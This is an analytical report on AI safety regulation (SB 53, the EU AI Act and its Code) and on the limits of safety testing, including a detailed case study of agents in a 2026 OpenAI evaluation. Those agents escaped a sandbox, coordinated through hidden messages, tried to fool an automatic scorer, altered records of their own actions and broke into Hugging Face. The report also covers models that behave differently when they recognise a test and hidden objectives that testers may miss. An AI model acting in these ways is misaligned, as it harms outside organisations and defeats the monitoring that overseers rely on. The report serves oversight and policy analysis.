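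It isn't clear that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ever had legal force under SB 53. In December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose section on revisions follows the law's wording almost exactly. Stelling and colleagues scored the Responsible Scaling Policy instead because they considered it more comprehensive. If the compliance framework is the one that SB 53 obliges Anthropic to follow, a promise that appears only in the policy may have no force under the law, and Anthropic could drop it without giving the state a reason.

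Anthropic's promises about security audits became vaguer when they moved from its policy to its compliance framework. In the old policy, Anthropic expected the audits to include independent checks of its risk assessments, sample checks of its controls and regular attacks by well-known outside experts. In the compliance framework, it says only that its controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". A regulator may now be able to enforce this promise, but it commits Anthropic to much less.

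The compliance framework also contains probably the best example of a law adding to a company's safety commitments. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which is on the Code's list but not in SB 53. When Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks, only Google DeepMind's covered all four risk areas they looked for, including manipulation. The compliance framework also has a changelog, which SB 53 does not require. But Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from its website, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

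Companies that sign the Code have less freedom to rewrite their commitments. They must explain to the AI Office how and why each update changed their framework, and they can't remove the Code's own rule against going ahead with a model whose risk is unacceptable.

### What OpenAI's framework allows

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined how firmly OpenAI's April 2025 framework commits the company to anything. They used affordance theory, which studies what an object allows or encourages people to do. A speed bump, for example, discourages fast driving but does not prevent it. They asked whether each relevant clause demands, requests, encourages, discourages, allows or refuses an action by the people in charge.

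An analysis of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework found that it includes several safety measures but makes none mandatory. A Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice or decide without it, which OpenAI says prevents the group from "filibustering". The board can reverse leadership's decisions but does not have to. OpenAI may also reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must acknowledge the reduction publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and judge that the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully increase.

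Some of the criticism of OpenAI's framework goes too far. Coggins and colleagues object that it prioritizes only three of 24 categories of AI risk, but the 24 include environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems, which a framework about mass casualties need not cover. They also claim that the framework "encourages" the release of models with medium capabilities for severe harm. Their evidence is that OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" labels because it had not used them in practice, but this is closer to allowing such releases than to encouraging them.

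Coggins and colleagues also object that the framework is only a PDF file. SB 53 partly addresses this by making the document binding, but only as the company wrote it. The framework lets an executive overrule the safety group, so doing so may comply with the law even if it is reckless. A framework's requirements can also be unclear, as the complaint over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows.

### References to the AI Act on Hugging Face

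Hugging Face hosts millions of AI models, datasets and small applications, mostly from developers without a safety framework. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched its public records for references to the AI Act up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers. The search covered about 4.2 million repository cards (descriptions of a model, dataset or application), a million discussions and more than 70 million notes on file changes.

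Two people sorted the search results by hand and discarded more than half, often because "AIA" was the code for a language called Arosi. This left just over 1,500. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues give a total of over five million records, which seems to leave out the notes on changes. Even by that smaller total, fewer than one record in 3,000 mentioned the Act.

In the model cards, developers mostly claimed to comply with the Act or said who was responsible for complying, sometimes naming the user. They rarely explained how they complied. Some claimed the Act did not apply because their model was not general-purpose. In the discussions, people cited the Act when reporting alleged violations.

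These low numbers do not show that developers are ignoring the Act, because most of the models on the site are probably not general-purpose models, and a provider can publish the required documents without naming the law. The search also left out records in languages other than English, and the study provides very little information about the few companies with the strictest duties. A better test would be to pick models that the Act clearly covers and check for the summary of training content that Article 53 requires.

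### Separating the law from other causes

To measure SB 53's effect on these promises, researchers would need to compare developers that the law covers with similar ones that it does not, as in the comparison between Colorado and New Mexico. Suppose the share of weakenings among covered developers fell from 78% to 72%, the figures in Zhu's study. If the share among the other developers rose from 78% to 85% over the same period, the law would seem to have protected some promises. If it fell to 60%, the law would seem to have held back an improvement.

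No study compares the companies SB 53 covers with similar companies it exempts. Such a comparison group would be hard to find, because the exempt companies are smaller and have different investors and customers. Five of the twelve developers in Zhu's collection had published only one version of their framework, so they had no revisions to study. New York's RAISE Act won't help much, because it will cover mostly the same companies.

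Other things changed at the same time as the law. Models were approaching the levels at which the old promises would have become burdensome, and Anthropic gave this as a reason for revising its policy when it did. Competitors were also catching up. Companies prepared in advance too. Anthropic's compliance framework was ready in December 2025, so it would fall before the law in a comparison that starts on 1 January.

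Internal drafts and emails could show why a company changed a particular sentence, but researchers cannot see them. The AI Office receives every update from the companies that signed the Code, so it could calculate the silent revision rate for all of them, as Zhu points out. It could also ask a company why it dropped a promise and compare the answer with what the company did with its next model.

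Zhu's study can't show whether the laws led other developers to write their first framework, because all twelve developers in it had published one before the duties applied.

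## Whether the required tests can show that a model is safe

A company can keep every promise in its safety framework and still release a dangerous model if its tests miss the danger. In an evaluation, testers give the model tasks or requests and score what it does. If the model completes a dangerous task, they have shown that it has the capability. If it doesn't, it may lack the capability, but it may also have held back, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way or too few times.

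### How much a clean result proves

Suppose testers send a model 520 harmful requests, the number in a widely used public set called AdvBench, and it refuses them all. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁵²⁰. At a failure rate of 1% the chance is only 0.5%, so the testers can be fairly sure that the rate is lower. At 0.1% it is 59%, so they can't rule that rate out. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which a clean result would have a 5% chance:

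(1 − *p*)⁵²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.57%

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example in which a model that refused every request in testing could still comply with about 5,700 of a million similar requests. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, testers need 29, 299 or 2,995 tests without a failure to bring the upper bound on the failure rate below 10%, 1% or 0.1%, respectively.

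The table gives the chance that a model with a given true failure rate passes every test. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items.

| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

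These figures assume that the tests are independent, but test sets often contain many variations on one request. If each request had 25 versions and the model's answers to them were slightly correlated (0.1), the 520 tests would provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the bound would rise to roughly 2%.

The tests must also resemble real use. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test requests resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the tests represent the requests of determined attackers.

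Comparing two models takes even more tests. If one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, testers need about 3,679 requests for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This is a problem for the Code, which lets a company skip external evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one.

Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, rejects the conclusion that safety tests are worthless. If a model completes 520 tests without a failure, the odds that its failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3. Fixed test sets therefore give useful evidence about common harms but little about rare ones.

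Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed test set. Suppose a team can break the safeguards of 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If the team fails against a new model, that result is nine times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. A fixed test set would need about 4,400 requests to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of 0.1%. But the company has to know how often the team succeeds, which requires testing the team on a model already known to be dangerous. Kaur writes that companies often build such models but almost never publish the team's success rate. The AI Office could ask for that rate in every Model Report.

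Testers can also miss a kind of failure that nobody thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tests ways to set an upper bound on this risk, using 4,961 recorded coding sessions in which the right answer is known. One standard estimate divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If there are six such kinds after 3,000 sessions, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 0.2%. That is useful for a coding assistant, but a catastrophe could easily be among the kinds of failure not yet seen.

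Even an accurate bound on a model's risk can't show that the model is safe unless there is a limit to compare it with. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major regulatory framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. Under the Code, companies propose their own limits.

### A European proposal for safety benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing models. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) considers using benchmarks to decide which models get the AI Act's stricter duties. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published this external study, but the study's proposals are not the Commission's position.

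Vanschoren distinguishes a model's capability from the risk it poses. A model can be excellent at mathematics without being dangerous, while a weaker one might still give useful help with a cyberattack. General capability scores don't measure that kind of help, so Vanschoren proposes that safety tests consider both high capability and harmful behaviour. To limit costs, every general-purpose model would get a cheap first screening, and only the more capable ones, or those intended for sensitive uses such as medicine, would undergo expensive tests for specific risks.

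The proposal partly undermines its argument. The first screening measures general capability and checks for signs of manipulation and loss of control. A model with mediocre general scores but unusual skill in biology could pass it and never undergo the biological tests, unless its developer intended it for a sensitive field.

Vanschoren says that benchmarks for cyberattacks are fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. Many benchmarks cover only a narrow topic, and some use questions written by AI models, which can make them unreliable. Developers can also train a model to do well on public questions, so some benchmarks keep part of their questions private.

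Such imperfect tests can still reveal danger, which is the best argument for using them. Vanschoren reports that many models failed more than 10% of the time on AILuminate, a benchmark covering 12 kinds of hazard. A regulator can act on that result even if a good score would be only weak evidence of safety. Vanschoren also recommends expert testers and monitoring after release, because no fixed benchmark will catch every problem.

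### Properties that behaviour may not reveal

More questions would not help if a model hid the property that testers were looking for. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, base their argument on this possibility:

1. Governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape human control.
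2. Behavioural tests record only what the model does while testers are watching.
3. A model that conceals an objective during the tests can produce exactly the same record as one that has no such objective.
4. The record therefore cannot show which of the two models the testers have.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for showing that a capability exists or for measuring bias. They object to using such tests as proof that deception or a hidden objective is absent.

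The third step is correct, but the first overstates what the laws require. Neither Article 55 nor SB 53 requires proof that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu recognise that a company can comply without verifying the underlying claim. The danger is that the public or a regulator will treat compliance as proof that the model has no hidden objectives.

A common reply is that safety engineers in other fields, such as aviation, combine several kinds of evidence to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and never prove that a disaster is impossible. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers know much more about how aircraft fail, and that physics limits what an aircraft can do. A better reply is that a company can restrict what a model can do, so that its safety depends less on the model's goals. Testers can then attack the restrictions directly. This works only if the restrictions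 hold, and they did not in the July 2026 test failures.

Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model, such as the output of a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Such a probe would still be hard to use if deception were rare. If 100 of a million answers were deceptive, a probe that caught 95 of them would also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so fewer than one in 100 flagged answers would be deceptive.

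Outside evaluators also rarely have the access to a model's internals that such probes need. Seth and Sankarapu therefore suggest a voluntary trial first, with the model's weights sealed inside secure hardware. They say they would revise their view if behavioural tests began to routinely catch hidden objectives before release.

### Models that recognise a test

Current models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects published evidence of this. Anthropic found internal signs of recognition on about 26% of problems in a standard coding test and 16% in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. In a separate evaluation, about 9% of Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts included a statement by the model that it seemed to be in a test.

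When a model recognises that it is being tested, some conclusions become less reliable than others. If it writes working attack software during a test, it can write such software, even if it recognised the test. But a claim that it rarely deceives its users may be wrong, because it may behave better when it recognises a test. In an invented example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, below a limit of 10%. If recognising the test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%.

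It is still uncertain how much models change their behaviour when they recognise that they are being tested. In experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, the model took covert actions more often when the researchers reduced its awareness of being tested. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment on reasoning models with downloadable weights in which changing what the models wrote about being tested had at most small effects on their answers.

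*SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, also reports mixed results. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the other episodes. This does not show that suspicion made it safer, because episodes with more obvious hazards may also have looked more like tests. In one episode, the model suspected a test, considered refusing and then carried out the unsafe instruction anyway.

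Regulators could at least ask how easily models can recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool for measuring this. A clean result deserves less weight when models usually recognise the test.

A company may also change its AI system after the test. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, recorded 69,600 observations of an identifier that OpenAI attaches to its models' answers. Over two months, none of the six model names they followed kept a stable identifier, even those meant to refer to a fixed version. The changes may have been harmless, but outsiders could not confirm that a tested configuration was still in use.

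### Written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it can reveal what a model plans to do before it acts, or that the model suspects it is being tested. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all described their newest models as harder to monitor this way. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well it could monitor GPT-6 Astra, which can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind called monitoring Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging", although the model's reasoning remained legible and informative.

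Davies and Bearman want developers to report five indicators:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the reasoning and enough of the model's design to judge whether it needs written reasoning for hard tasks;
- how easily a person can read the reasoning;
- how faithfully it reflects what the model computes;
- how much harmful behaviour the monitoring misses;
- how much the reasoning adds to watching the model's actions alone.

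None of the three companies reports all five, but each of the five has been reported by at least one company. These reports mostly use the companies' own private tests, so outsiders can't easily repeat or compare them. Disclosure may also do little to change what companies do, since OpenAI reported Astra's decline and still released the model.

### Training compute as a trigger

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is the most suitable measure for choosing which models deserve scrutiny, partly because it correlates with capability. It also makes sense as a first filter because including a harmless model wastes some testing, whereas missing a dangerous one may mean that nobody has to test it.

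Heim also contributed to *Training Compute Thresholds*, another Joint Research Centre study, by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025). They still prefer compute to the alternatives but say its link with capability has weakened, partly because of the computation that models do after training. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less training. Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which would require updating it regularly.

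A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful over time. Compute for the largest models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate, the largest training runs grow 64-fold in three years, and the same threshold will include many models that are no longer among the most advanced. Better algorithms will also give more models below the threshold dangerous capabilities. The Commission can update the threshold under Article 51(3), but raising it to exclude less advanced models would also exclude more models with dangerous capabilities.

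*Beyond Training* (2026) says that no existing compute threshold imposes duties based on the computing power a model uses when it answers. Two customers could run the same model with very different amounts of computation, and tests at the lower amount might miss what the model can do at the higher one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that regulators rely on the figures companies report and have no independent way to check them.

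Specialised models can also fall outside the testing requirements. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model, as posing systemic risk even though it was trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. The Commission would first have to accept that a model built for proteins is general-purpose.

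The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Only one of the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act concerns compute, according to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025). One study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores from many benchmarks to identify the models with the most advanced capabilities. Another proposes taking the number of users into account, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*.

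These powers correct some of the threshold's errors, but officials must first notice the model and gather evidence about it. The developer has no duty to look for systemic risks until officials designate the model. SB 53 gives California no similar power to apply its rules to a smaller but dangerous model.

### Models that companies use internally

Companies use their newest models to write code, generate training data and test other models, sometimes long before release. A faulty or compromised model could introduce weaknesses into its successor, or distort the tests meant to detect them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines what outsiders learn about these internal uses.

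The Code requires Model Reports to describe how a company uses its model, and SB 53 requires regular summaries of risk from internal use. Charnock and colleagues find that neither specifies which details to disclose. Another weakness is that the AI Act excludes models used only for research before they reach the market.

Companies already publish some information about how they use their own models, but each company chooses what to include. Anthropic disclosed that its staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of the model's development, after a 24-hour period of alignment tests. OpenAI has described how it monitors internal coding agents and said that its researchers used its Codex model to debug the training of Codex releases.

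Charnock and colleagues propose a common list covering capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They would give priority to four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
- How do the internal model's capabilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards apply to it?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

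Developers would report at least every 90 days, and sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. The public would get a summary, and only regulators and trusted evaluators would receive sensitive details, which would reduce the risk of revealing trade secrets or weaknesses in the safeguards.

The last question is especially useful because its answer is a number that regulators can track over time. If the share of reviewed changes fell from 90% to 20% in a year, regulators would know that people were checking much less of the work, even without a reliable test of the model's intentions.

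A company could still report a misleading number. Its published framework creates a record, but the framework describes what the company plans to do, and outsiders can't compare the plan with internal practice. Charnock and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they think, partly because of this record, that the company would have little incentive to mislead. Direct access is a better check. METR has examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and one of its researchers spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses.

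### Duties that could help without good tests

The duties that depend most on good tests are placing a model in a risk tier, choosing safeguards for that tier and deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A test that misses a dangerous capability can make all three decisions wrong. The Model Report would then pass the mistaken conclusion on to the regulator, and more detail in the report would help only if it let an expert see why the test was inadequate.

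Protecting a model's weights from theft can help even when the company has misjudged the model, because the protection does not depend on what the model can do. Hired attackers can also test this protection without working out the model's intentions. The Code's exemption for less capable models requires a comparison of capabilities, but most of its security measures do not.

Employees may know that their company skipped a test, ignored a bad result or used an unreleased model carelessly. Where this breaks the law, whistleblower protection lets them report it without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

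Incident reporting draws on real use, which involves far more requests than any test. Suppose a model fails once in every 100,000 requests of a certain kind. A set of 520 tests has about a 0.5% chance of revealing the failure, but a service that receives a million such requests a day will fail about ten times daily. The company still has to notice these failures, which becomes harder as the model's reasoning becomes less readable. Most would probably cause too little harm for either law to require a report, although a regulator could use them as an early warning of a serious incident.

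## What the 2026 agent incidents show about the rules

The most alarming AI failures of 2026 happened during the companies' own tests. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators have published accounts of the attack, so we can check each legal duty against what happened.

### The attack on Hugging Face

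OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it had switched off the safeguards that block such requests from customers, to measure everything the models could do. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold. Most of the damage came from agents on a more persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

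The test contributed to the problem because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's trials, and some of these were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, found a place to leave each other messages, and eventually reached the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but thought it would help the group.

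OpenAI describes the agents as looking for the answers to the test. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer and went to great lengths to evade that check, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched it on.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses. None of the accounts mentions an injury.

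### Who knew, and when

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission during training | Nothing |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to the ExploitGym test; on-call staff advise that they need not stop it | Nothing |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software service | Nothing |
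| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the cyber tests after repairs | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose model was behind it | An AI agent attacked Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to the connection, and it tells Hugging Face | No change |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | OpenAI's agents did it |
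| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | Most of the details, including the warnings from May onwards |

OpenAI made its role in the attack public a day after it found the connection. That is fast, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to the police, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role quiet. The earlier warnings are better evidence of what a company discloses when nobody outside knows about a problem. OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet about eight weeks before the announcement. The company writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July.

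### Whether OpenAI's framework covered a model under test

SB 53 requires large developers to have a framework whether or not they have released the model in question. One of the ten topics the framework must address is catastrophic risk from internal use of the developer's models, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight. That fairly describes what happened in July. It is less clear that running a test counts as "internal use", because the statute does not define the term. Under the law's instructions for incident reports, reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report should include whether the incident was "associated with internal use of a frontier model", so legislators expected some incidents to start inside a company.

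Both models would also have to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI says the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but does not give either model's training compute.

Even if the duty applied, OpenAI had to do only what its own framework promised. The April 2025 version requires safeguards during development only for models at the "Critical" level. OpenAI does not say in its technical report which level either model was at. If neither was Critical, the company could probably test them in a weak sandbox without breaking its promise. If one was, the attorney general would have a much stronger case, but would need internal documents to make it.

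OpenAI's other duties in California add little here. The law requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a model, so OpenAI did not need one for the research model. Developers must also send the state summaries of risk from internal use, but they do so through a confidential channel, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes. A summary sent in June could have mentioned the agents' behaviour in May, but outsiders cannot find out whether it did.

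### Whether it was a critical safety incident

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, from bodily injury up to a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face could qualify only under the fourth, which concerns a model that deceives its developer. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) find every element of the definition uncertain.

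The model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR has since found that at least 20% of the agents it studied were clearly interested in altering the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records contained successful alterations, all on a small scale. This strengthens the case for deception, but in the cases METR saw, the agents wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not people, and it is debatable whether a scorer is a control or a form of monitoring. The sandbox was certainly a control, but the agents escaped from it mostly by hacking rather than deception. A court would have to decide whether deceiving one system while breaking out of another meets the requirement.

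The deception must also occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads this as exempting the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exemption more narrowly, which fits the words better because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking of assigned targets, not deception or an attack on another company. If any safety test counted, a developer could avoid reporting almost anything by calling it an evaluation.

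The hardest condition to meet is that the event demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The incident was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which SB 53 counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena point out that the incident fell far short of such harm. But a prosecutor could quote OpenAI's own description of the agents' cyber capabilities as "a critical shift in the security landscape".

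California's officials have taken the narrower view. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This reading is defensible, but Snow gave it 16 days before METR published the evidence of tampering, and no court has ruled on it.

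OpenAI would have had a much weaker argument for staying silent under the July 2025 draft, before the September 2025 amendments added the condition about catastrophic risk and stopped covering loss of control that damaged only property. State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047, his earlier bill, would have covered the attack too. That is plausible but uncertain, because SB 1047 also limited reporting to incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

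### Whether the AI Act covered it

The AI Act raises a separate problem for each model, because only one was on the market. Article 3 excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". This seems to exclude the research model, which OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, and agents running on it took part in the attack. One of them ran code on a Hugging Face production server, and another copied a few rows of private data into a public dataset.

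The Act regulates the model rather than the product built around it, and most of the safeguards missing from the version OpenAI tested belonged to the product. That would weaken any argument by OpenAI that the tested version was not the product it sold. If the Act is read this way, European law covers the model that did less damage but not the one that did more.

The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law, and does not list cyberattacks. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, which might count as harm to property, although it has not published its losses. If the agents obtained Europeans' personal data, the attack might also have involved a breach of fundamental-rights law, but the published accounts do not settle this.

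The Code is stricter, and OpenAI has signed it. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when they know or reasonably suspect that their model was involved. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that period would have started by 20 July and ended by 25 July. The attack may therefore have been reportable under the Code, which OpenAI signed voluntarily. It is arguable whether the Act itself required a report, and California officials say the attack was exempt under their state's rules.

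The Commission could not have fined OpenAI at the time, because its power to fine began on 2 August. It had also promised leniency to signatories during the first year. Nobody has yet tested whether it can penalise a failure to report that began before 2 August.

### No public record of a report

No public evidence shows that OpenAI reported the attack to California's Office of Emergency Services or the European AI Office. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not say which ones.

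OpenAI may still have filed a report. CalMatters (2025) explained before SB 53 took effect that the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, and that the state office will not publish its first report about them before 2027. Under the Code, companies also report to the AI Office, not to the public. Snow's statement suggests that California did not expect a report, but a company can send one when it is unsure whether the law requires it.

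Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the August hearing, said there that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the chair of the responsible committee cannot tell, researchers outside the legislature probably cannot measure compliance either.

A report under SB 53 would also have given the state very little information. It must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether internal use was involved. METR's investigators needed six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and roughly $400,000 in computing credits to understand what the agents had done. But their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security failure and the quality of the company's own investigation. An official would have to assess all three to decide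 whether OpenAI had followed its framework.

### Whether earlier reporting could have helped

A report about the attack itself would have come too late to prevent it, so the earlier warnings are more interesting. If the law had made each of them reportable, the deadline would have been 15 days under SB 53's rule or 72 hours under that of New York's RAISE Act, which defines an incident the same way and starts in 2027.

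| What OpenAI learned | Date | Report due after 15 days | Report due after 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet during training | About 26 May | 10 June | 29 May |
| Agents were misusing an internal service | 27 June | 12 July | 30 June |
| Agents had taken control of that service | 5 July | 20 July | 8 July |
| Agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | 20 July | 4 August | 23 July |

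The attack began on 11 July. Under a 15-day deadline, only the report on the May events would have arrived before then, whereas a 72-hour deadline would have meant that the first three reports did, though the third by only three days.

Somebody would still have had to act on them. OpenAI's own responders knew on 27 June that agents in the test were misusing an internal service, and they let the test continue. An official with a short summary would have had to see a danger that the responders missed, and then persuade or order the company to stop. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to halt a test.

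Better monitoring inside the company might have helped more. OpenAI estimates that its current system for reading agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident in detail. At the time, OpenAI already monitored its internal coding agents this way but had mostly not extended the monitoring to research workloads. A duty to monitor models during tests would have applied directly to that gap, but neither SB 53 nor the Code states one in those terms.

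### Anthropic's breaches

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents within days. Turkey's Anadolu Agency reported that three Anthropic models, one of them internal, had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that Meta had made a similar disclosure and that none of these events triggered California's law.

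If Anthropic had left the test environment open by mistake, its models may not have needed to subvert any control, and the deception category would fit its case even less well than OpenAI's. The exclusion for evaluations does cover an earlier Anthropic test, because the company had asked for the escape. KQED describes a researcher who challenged an early version of the Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message, which it did.

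The comparison makes it less likely that the July attack came only from one company's carelessness. It does not help separate the effect of the law from other causes, because Anthropic was also subject to SB 53 and had also signed the Code. Both companies discovered that a test of hacking ability can put outsiders at risk. The laws' incident definitions cover that risk poorly because they mostly apply only after physical harm.

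### What the companies changed, and why

OpenAI has published by far the most detail about its response:

- On 20 July it blocked the ExploitGym evaluation and cut back the network connections of its research systems.
- By 23 July it had shut down the work of the research model's whole family and locked away the weights.
- On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.
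- By 26 August it was moving risky tests into stronger isolation and extending its monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and evaluation. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
- On 16 September it adopted a policy on disclosing such incidents, promising transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*.
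- It later shelved a planned release.

SB 53 and the AI Act probably had little to do with the first three steps. OpenAI took them within five days, before the Commission could fine anyone, and California's officials thought SB 53 did not apply. The alert that began OpenAI's response concerned an attack on its own infrastructure, in which agents had gained control of parts of its cloud systems. Any company would try to stop such an attack, even without a law on AI.

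Older laws may have mattered more, since breaking into another company's computers can be a crime and the victim can sue. Hugging Face had gone to the police before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. By 20 July, OpenAI's lawyers would have known that containing the incident and disclosing it quickly would look better in court than delaying.

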